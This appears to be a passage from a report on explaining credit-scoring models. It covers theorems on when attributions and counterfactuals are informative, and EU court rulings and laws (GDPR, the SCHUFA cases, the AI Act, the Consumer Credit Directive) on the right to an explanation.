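*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even when the model is simple. It proves that attributions to individual inputs cannot represent certain very simple functions that have only one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to whole groups of inputs can. This fits the finding that good tools agreed more often on credit models once researchers grouped related inputs.

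Correlated inputs cause a further problem when a lender retrains its model. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of such inputs cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. A faithful ranking has to follow the model, so it may reverse after retraining, and a ranking that stays the same will then be wrong about some of the models. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the four-line core proof. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the proof's assumption, but not that a particular lender's models meet that assumption.

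### What an explanation rules out

These theorems each concern particular questions or properties. Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be at all. Suppose a person knows only that the model f belongs to some set of functions F. When she learns the output for her case x₀, she can discard every function that gives a different output there. When she also receives an explanation E, she can discard every function that would have a different explanation:

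$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of the functions the model could be computing, as when a lender invents a reason without looking at the model. Ruling out a few functions may not help much either. For example, a decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out only the trees that jump exactly there.

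Günther and colleagues therefore require the second set to be less complex than the first. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. A computer draws n cases at random, gives each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and looks for the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{g \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

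A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because random labels agree with it as often as they disagree. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. The explanation is informative if

$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

For a linear model, a gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function. The gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs. Among the functions with the right output at x₀, the one that best fits the random labels can be changed only in a region around x₀ too small to contain any labelled cases, so that its slope at x₀ matches the explanation. The changed function fits the labels just as well, so the explanation leaves the complexity the same as before.

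This argument also applies to the interventional version of SHAP, even though it uses the model's outputs for many other cases. Its values depend only on the overall average and on cases that share at least one exact value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit the random labels in regions small enough to avoid all those cases, so SHAP values are uninformative about such trees. The same is true when the model adds up a separate deep tree for each input. SHAP then reports each tree's contribution exactly, so a completely accurate explanation can still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

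Whether a counterfactual is informative depends on what it guarantees. If the lender only names a changed application that it would accept, the explanation is uninformative for sufficiently rich sets of models. If the lender also guarantees that it would reject every closer application, the explanation is informative even for those sets. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the closest.

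### When explanations become informative

An explanation becomes informative if the person knows that the model is simple in a suitable way. For gradients, Günther and colleagues require limits on both the slope and how quickly it changes:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \alpha, \qquad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta\,\|x - y\|$$

The first limit is not enough by itself, because the function could still turn sharply just beyond the applicant's case.

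Suppose an applicant scores 0.60, and her score rises at a rate of 0.004 for each £1,000 of income. If the lender guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.0002 for each £1,000 of income, she can work out that a £10,000 pay rise would bring her score to between 0.63 and 0.65. Without the guarantee, she could not reliably predict the effect of that pay rise from the rate alone.

SHAP is informative for decision trees whose depth has a known limit, if the complexity test uses enough cases. Such a tree has too few regions to both fit every set of labels and keep the average that the SHAP values require. The lender can also add information to the explanation instead of simplifying the model. A gradient becomes informative if the model's slope has a known limit and the lender guarantees that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. An explanation under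 Article 86 of the EU AI Act could include such a guarantee.

Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on both the model and what the recipient knows. If a lender uses a shallow tree but does not tell the applicant, she cannot rule out a deep one. Even if the lender told her, she would have to trust the lender unless someone inspected the model.

Günther and colleagues determine only whether an explanation provides information, not how much. A very large β still counts as a limit, although it may be too large to help the applicant. Image classifiers can have low curvature and high accuracy, so the condition does not restrict organisations to scorecards. Nobody has established what limit would make explanations useful in practice.

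### Whether trained models escape the theorems

A good objection to these results is that training does not produce arbitrary functions. The proofs often rely on models designed to make explanation methods fail, and a credit model trained on real applicants may behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training could add structure that makes attributions more useful than their theorem suggests.

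They first consider a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of these curves. The failures therefore extend beyond a few contrived models, although these curves are not trained models.

Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval. They varied one input at a time to see whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it, then checked how well attributions predicted the answers. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because those networks were fairly simple. On images, all the methods did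 about as well as guessing. These results suggest that ordinary training does not remove the problem, but results from small networks on standard data sets are weak evidence about a bank's model.

Some narrower questions have reliable answers. To find out whether a model responds to a particular input, an inspector can change that input repeatedly and run the model each time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random trials will never give a false alarm and will detect a real effect with probability

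$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Here δ is the range of changes tried, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is a known limit on how fast the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five trials detect it about 92% of the time. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. A computer can do this easily, but the inspector needs access to the model and some guarantee about L. Even with that guarantee, the theorem would still apply to SHAP and integrated gradients.

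Another objection is that an applicant wants to understand one decision, not reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods examine the model's behaviour in other cases, so the explanations they produce should reveal something about it. This is reasonable for a regulator, but less so for an applicant. If she knows nothing else about the invented lender's model, learning that it would have accepted her at noon may be uninformative by their measure, because it adds only one known case, but it tells her how to get the loan. Their theorems are a serious obstacle to using single explanations to audit a model, but they do not show that such explanations are useless to their recipients.

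### Faithful to what?

A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring only that an explanation be faithful to the model. But Shanklin and colleagues show that this requirement is incomplete. In their example, a model with four inputs gives a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations score as follows on the measures introduced earlier:

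| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on a different measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, the second identifies the best pair of inputs to keep, and the third identifies the most damaging pair to remove.

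Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that they differ in how they interpret an explanation, which altered cases they use to test it, and how they combine the results. They argue that differences in precision do not explain why the measures conflict. A list of inputs can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The word "faithful" does not specify which, so someone must decide what an explanation means before testing whether it is true.

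They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the cut-off, because the notice should show an applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

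The purpose helps less when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
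| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries if the lender ranked factors by their Shapley shares. It would list credit history and use of credit if the lender ranked them by the effect of correcting each one alone. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit, only the second notice would prompt her to check it. But the second method would give no weight to either of two factors if each were enough to add the 4 points, because correcting only one would change nothing.

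Both columns accurately describe the model. Regulation B requires notices to give the principal reasons, but it does not specify how to rank factors that act together, so requiring faithful explanations would not settle which notice to send. A regulator that mainly wanted applicants to find errors could require notices to list the facts that, if corrected alone or together, would reverse the decision. An inspector with access to the model could then check whether a notice listed them.

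## What European courts and regulators require, 2018 to 2026

US law clearly requires creditors to give refused applicants reasons, but European courts first had to decide whether organisations must explain individual decisions to the people affected or only describe their systems in general terms. They decided this in cases about drivers' accounts, a mobile phone contract and German credit scores.

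### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers in Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not based solely on automated processing because its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. This narrows the loophole that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out in 2017, because a Dutch company that relies on human review now has to show that the reviewer actually assesses the case.

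The other two cases concerned software that assigned rides, set fares or, at Ola, estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. The court ordered the companies to explain several of these systems and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the information altogether. The companies' engineers could have listed each system's main factors without LIME or SHAP.

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), a survey of European case law by the legal scholars Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, covers three kinds of dispute: when the right to an explanation applies, what the explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. The Amsterdam cases raised all three, but a Dutch appeal court could not settle them for the rest of the European Union.

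### When a credit score is itself a decision

A lender refused credit to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said the lender had made the decision. The lender knew only the score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a Berlin lawyer calls this "organised irresponsibility", because banks referred people to SCHUFA and SCHUFA referred them back to the banks.

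The woman's case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the court held that it could, if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the duty to provide the information would fall on the lender, which would not have it, rather than on the bureau that did.

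Under the ruling, Article 22 bans such a score unless one of its exceptions applies, and the bureau must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

Both effects depend on what the lender does with the score. If one bank refuses everybody below 90% and another weighs the score among many other factors, the same score may be an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. A refused applicant rarely knows which kind of bank she has dealt with. In an Austrian case from June 2026, published on the legal site gesetzefinden.at (2026), a mail-order company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments. It could base the refusal on an outside bureau's negative report or on its own internal score, and a customer would not see which one it had used.

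Some German courts have given SCHUFA's critics little help. In January 2026 the Higher Regional Court (OLG) in Bamberg issued a preliminary notice, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The court took the view that Article 22 applies only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility, and that creating or passing on a score is not enough. This is compatible with the CJEU's ruling only if a bank that simply follows the score does not count as intervening. Even then, the applicant would have to find out whether the bank had simply followed the score.

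The woman who had sued over her score waited two more years for a judgment in her own case. According to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, the Wiesbaden Administrative Court held in December 2025 that abstract or general information did not satisfy the GDPR, and that SCHUFA owed her an individual account of the procedures and principles it had actually applied to her. The court ordered the state's data protection authority to act against SCHUFA and let the authority choose how, but did not directly order SCHUFA to provide the account.

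### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The Wiesbaden court's wording closely follows the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, which the CJEU had suspended until it decided SCHUFA's. Austria's data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic to CK, and in 2019 a federal court found that the company had not done so. That decision was final, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU what "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes.

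The CJEU first compared the regulation's language versions. In Dutch and Portuguese, the word for "meaningful" suggests that the information must be useful; in Romanian, relevant; and in Spanish and Polish, important. The English and German words can also mean that people must be able to understand the information. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It took the phrase "procedure and principles" from the Czech and Polish words for "logic".

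The court then reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let a person express her view of the decision and contest it, and that she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. Reading Article 15 together with recital 71, it concluded that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The court thus combined the two routes to such a right that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had foreseen, using the recital only to interpret a binding article.

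An organisation must now explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The organisation must provide it however complex the system is. The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

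Different explanation methods could meet different parts of this duty:

| Part of the explanation | What could supply it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the organisation used | A list of the model's inputs | The conditional version of SHAP can give a share to data the model never used |
| The procedure and principles applied to her data | The points from a readable model, or an attribution with its baseline | A surrogate may follow a different procedure from the model |
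| How far different data would have changed the result | A counterfactual explanation, or a rerun of the model with altered data | The organisation chooses which changes to mention |

The Vienna court may accept what the last row describes, but not every organisation has to provide it. It is also the easiest part to check, because anyone with the model can run the altered data through it. But Dun & Bradstreet produced the score, and the phone operator refused the contract. Unless Dun & Bradstreet knew the operator's cut-off, it could tell CK which changes would have raised her score but not which would have got her the contract.

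The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, at least in a basic sense. The result that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK conflicted with the profiling that led to her being refused. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed this, the company would have to explain how the actual profiling produced its result. A clear and believable account of a different calculation would not be enough. By the same reasoning, a lender could not rely on a surrogate model that attributed a refusal to the applicant's income when the real model ignored income.

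The phrase leaves open which true explanation to give. In the earlier example of credit history and late payments, two ways of ranking the factors gave different main reasons, and both described the procedure the lender actually applied. The CJEU did not choose between such explanations or say how to measure faithfulness. It also requires the explanation to be concise, so some of the procedure has to be left out.

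The Vienna judges had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. They feared her right to an explanation would be worthless if a company could give her false information undetected. The CJEU said she can use her general right of access to check that her data are correct. It did not give her a right to the list of other scores that the Vienna court's expert had wanted for comparison.

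If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot fix the outcome of that balancing in advance.

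This procedure puts the relevant material before someone who could test the explanation against the model. The GDPR also lets authorities demand all the information they need to do their work. But when the Vienna judges asked whether an authority or court must independently verify that an explanation is accurate, the CJEU mentioned only the balancing of interests in its answer. An authority could therefore decide how much of an explanation CK may see before checking whether the explanation is true, or without checking at all.

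### An order to remove one item at a time

Two months after the CJEU's judgment, the Regional Court in Bayreuth, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data about the claimant, what her score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The court thus specified an explanation method, a feature attribution that measures the effect of removing each input in turn. Until then, SCHUFA had disclosed only general facts, such as that defaults, insolvencies and frequent changes of address lower a score.

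The method may give odd results even for a simple model. Blasek (2025) names logistic regression as an example of the statistical methods that German law allowed for credit scores. Such a model converts its weighted total s into a probability p:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose that b is 3, a past default lowers the total by 1.5, and several recent moves lower it by 0.5. A person with both has a total of 1.

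| Data in the calculation | Total | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Default and moves | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| Moves only | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| Default only | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| Neither | 3.0 | 95.3% |

Removing the default raises her score by 19.3 percentage points, and removing the moves raises it by 8.7. Both figures are correct, but removing both raises her score by only 22.2 points, not the 28 she would get by adding them. If SCHUFA gave her the effects on the total instead, they would add up exactly, but few people would know what a loss of 1.5 meant.

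The order suits entries that can be absent, such as a recorded default. It is less clear what a score "without" her date of birth would be, since the model requires some value in its place and SCHUFA would have to choose a baseline.

Blasek calls SCHUFA's scoring a black box because the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2014 that its details were protected as trade secrets. If a credit bureau published a logistic regression with a moderate number of inputs, people could read it without a post-hoc explanation tool.

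### The German rulings of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice returned to SCHUFA's scores on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought under the GDPR. The claimants had asked in 2023 how SCHUFA calculated their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters they received. Each listed the stored data and the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the past year, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit activity, current use of credit and length of credit history. The letters did not explain how much each type had contributed to the scores.

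In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted its criteria. The Federal Court of Justice overturned these orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not established whether any of the scores had been decisive for a company's dealings with the claimants, as the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling requires.

The judges made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, a claimant has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig compares this to assuming that lightning caused the thunder that came soon after it. According to Rijo, the judgments name six higher regional courts that had asked too much of claimants.

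SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the written reasons were much less favourable to it. The court rejected its general argument that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the court found the 2023 letters insufficient. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges considered too vague.

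Grouping the inputs may make an explanation more reliable but less specific, as in the American credit study. A person who learns that past defaults counted most still has to work out which default, but SCHUFA's letter lists the stored entries, so she can look for one that is not hers. If SCHUFA used a complex model, average weights might not describe her case.

The rulings do not cover people who have not yet suffered a disadvantage. The judges questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers who ask about themselves and which no company uses to make a decision. Someone who sees a poor base score and wants to improve it before applying for a mortgage may therefore have no right to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

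Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb told the Berliner Morgenpost (*Schufa*) that requirements like this gradually hollow out the right of access. Hubrig objects that people can examine the system only after it has excluded them. The GDPR gives this criticism some support. Article 15 grants the information "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves room for other cases, and the CJEU has said that the article forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which apply before any decision. The Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), however, considers SCHUFA's claim of victory too simple, because the court confirmed that claims are possible and made them easier to prove.

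### SCHUFA's new points table

The October rulings concern a type of score that SCHUFA is already replacing. Since 17 March 2026 it has used a new score based on points for twelve criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and any missed payments. According to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, the total runs from 100 to 999, 779 or more counts as "excellent", and the old scores are to disappear by the end of 2028.

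SCHUFA's new score is a scorecard, so if the company shows a person her points for each criterion, she can add them up herself. The GDPR does not require a readable model, and SCHUFA could have kept the old score and added explanation software, but it changed the model. This is some evidence against the claim that legal duties mainly produce compliance tools.

Court cases probably influenced SCHUFA's decision to introduce the new score. It did so after losing before the CJEU and while the German appeals were pending, and Hubrig argues that SCHUFA has only ever become more transparent when courts or scandals forced it to. But critics had complained for years that the old score was a black box, so bad publicity may also have played a part. SCHUFA's internal papers might show which mattered more.

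The points table also does not show how SCHUFA decided how many points each criterion was worth. In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA kept millions of outdated records, which it used to train models and calculate historical scores. Hubrig recounts that people who requested their data had not been told about these records. A person could therefore add up her points correctly without knowing that an old record of hers had helped to set them. SCHUFA said it needed the archive to develop its scores scientifically, but announced in October that it would include the archived records when answering data requests.

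dpa-AFX reports that 55.6% of Germans surveyed had never requested their scores. An authority's inspection is therefore more likely than individual requests to reveal an error in the model itself, as opposed to one in a person's file.

### The fine on Uber

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities cooperate, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. France's authority passed it to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

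The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken two rules. Its software automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly, and it permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. These automated decisions violated Article 22, and fully explaining them would not have made them lawful.

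Uber also violated Article 13 by giving drivers too little information about these automated decisions. That duty applies before any decision, so Uber could have met it and still violated Article 22.

The EDPB gives only the total fine, so it is unclear how much of it was for the lack of information. The case shows that ignoring the GDPR can be expensive. It does not show that authorities check whether explanations are faithful, because Uber's fault was saying too little, and the summary does not mention any test of an explanation against the software.

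Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, and has appealed. For other companies, the safest response to the fine may be to have an employee properly assess each case before suspending anyone. That would protect drivers from software mistakes, but the decision would no longer be based solely on automated processing. On the narrower reading of Article 15, the company would then not have to explain the software's logic to the driver.

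### What courts and legislators have still to settle

The Dresden court must now determine whether SCHUFA's scores were decisive for the four claimants. If they were, it must decide how detailed the account of the weighting has to be. It may also have to address how anyone can check that the account is true, a question the CJEU left open.

Those cases fall under the old law. A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act, section 37a, was set to take effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), an association of technology companies, welcomed the aim of creating legal certainty after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling but argued that the draft did not achieve it. Its objections included a complete ban on using address data in scores. An inspector could check compliance with such a ban from a list of the model's inputs, without judging any explanation.

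Commentators disagree about how much the new provision helps people who have not been refused anything. Reuters reports that it obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not a score has led to a refused loan or tenancy. Hubrig expects it to keep the GDPR's threshold, so that people would still have to show that a score was decisive. If Reuters is right, a German could ask for an explanation and correct her file before applying for a loan.

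In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Lenders could then use the contract exception more easily, and refused applicants would depend more on their right to contest the decision and on the explanation they need to do so.

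## Explanation duties in the EU AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive, 2021 to 2026

Many of the European disputes over credit scores depended on whether software had made the decision almost alone, because the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only if it had. In 2021 the European Commission proposed two further laws, the AI Act and a new Consumer Credit Directive. The final versions also cover decisions in which software only advised a person. The EU adopted the directive in 2023 and the Act in 2024, then postponed most of the Act's duties for credit scoring.

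### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the rules for lifts and medical devices, which also carry a CE mark. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

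| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions on the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, and on how to interpret its output |
| 14 | Provider | The deployer's staff | A system that a person can effectively oversee |
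| 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about her |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person, on request | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

The applicant receives only the notice and the explanation. The bank must supply both for a system it did not build, so its explanation depends on the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it properly. That standard covers the bank's own use, and Article 13 does not mention Article 86, which negotiators added late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). A bank that wants to answer applicants properly should agree with the provider on what information it will receive before signing the contract.

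Hummel and colleagues applied the Act to software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, which helps coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. Two of the five researchers worked for the company developing the software. The researchers found that the Act imposes duties without concrete technical requirements and rarely addresses the needs of the clinicians who use the predictions. In a bank, the loan officer is in the same position as these clinicians. The researchers think explanation methods could help fill this gap, but they do not think these methods can meet all the Act's requirements.

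A company that sells credit models can certify them itself. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, as a recital of the amending law notes (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Authorities can examine a model's documentation later. Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if its work requires it. The documentation could show how the model treats applicants in general, which an explanation of one applicant's decision would not.

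### Three rights to an explanation

A refused applicant may now have a right to an explanation under three EU laws. The table compares the GDPR with *Article 86* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) and the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023).

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
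| What it covers | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, with such effects, if the person considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Assessments of a consumer's creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit bureau | The deployer | The creditor |
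| Content | The logic involved, its significance and its envisaged consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
| Exceptions | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data | Exceptions in EU or national law, and systems for critical infrastructure | None in the article itself |

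Suppose a bank's software rates an applicant as too risky, and a loan officer reads her file carefully, agrees and refuses the loan. The officer's review probably takes the decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers it because the officer decided on the basis of the software's output.

The content of the explanation also differs, since Article 86 covers the human part of the procedure but does not mention the system's logic. The main elements of a refusal might include the bank's policy of rejecting anyone with a current default, or the officer's doubts about a payslip, neither of which would appear in an attribution of the model's score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly. The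 wording of Article 86 supports a broad interpretation because it requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision rather than of the score.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 adds little there. Because of the directive, it may add equally little for ordinary consumer loans. It will matter most for decisions that neither law covers, such as a manager's choice from a shortlist produced by recruitment software, or a mortgage refusal, since the directive does not cover mortgages.

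The European Commission named the transparency of machine-learning credit assessments as one of its concerns when it proposed the directive. Article 18(8) is wider than Article 86 in one respect, because a consumer does not have to show that the decision harmed her. She can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation", give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation is part of a right to human intervention, so a person at the bank has to deal with her case.

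If a bank uses automated processing and refuses an applicant credit, Article 18(9) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires it to tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The bank does not have to give its reasons in that message, so an applicant who never asks for them may never learn them.

The directive also contains rules that an inspector can check without judging any explanation. A creditor may not use sensitive data, such as health information, and may not treat social networks as an outside source of information. It must document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used.

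Unlike the AI Act, the directive takes effect through national laws. Member states had to adopt these by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023) records.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, includes creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected.

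The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended Article 113, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the default application date, and none of its exceptions covers Chapter IX. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since that date. Another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also warns companies not to assume a blanket postponement.

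The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act probably gives applicants nothing yet. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, but Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the practical reach of the right follows the timetable for high-risk systems. A court could perhaps avoid this problem by applying the list in Annex III directly, without relying on Article 6.

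Article 111(2) is harder to avoid. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the Chapter III duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The only general exception is the Act's bans on certain practices, which apply regardless. Deployers count as operators, and any system a bank uses before December 2027 is in service before the duties begin. On this reading, Article 86 cannot yet help any of the bank's applicants.

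The exemption continues after December 2027. According to a recital of the amending regulation, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. A software company that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to another bank in 2029 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Two applicants refused in 2029 could have different rights because one bank's model was older. Lenders retrain their models, so the exemption's reach depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

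The exemption can also be read more narrowly. The same recital presents it as a way to give providers time and spare them new certification, but a bank can explain a decision without redesigning or recertifying anything. A court that gave weight to this purpose might apply Article 86 to older systems. Until one does, applicants have a firmer basis for their requests in the GDPR and the directive.

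### How providers are preparing

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that set out Articles 9 to 15 and 17 in more detail. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to meet the duties it covers. These standards were late, which was one reason for the postponement. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

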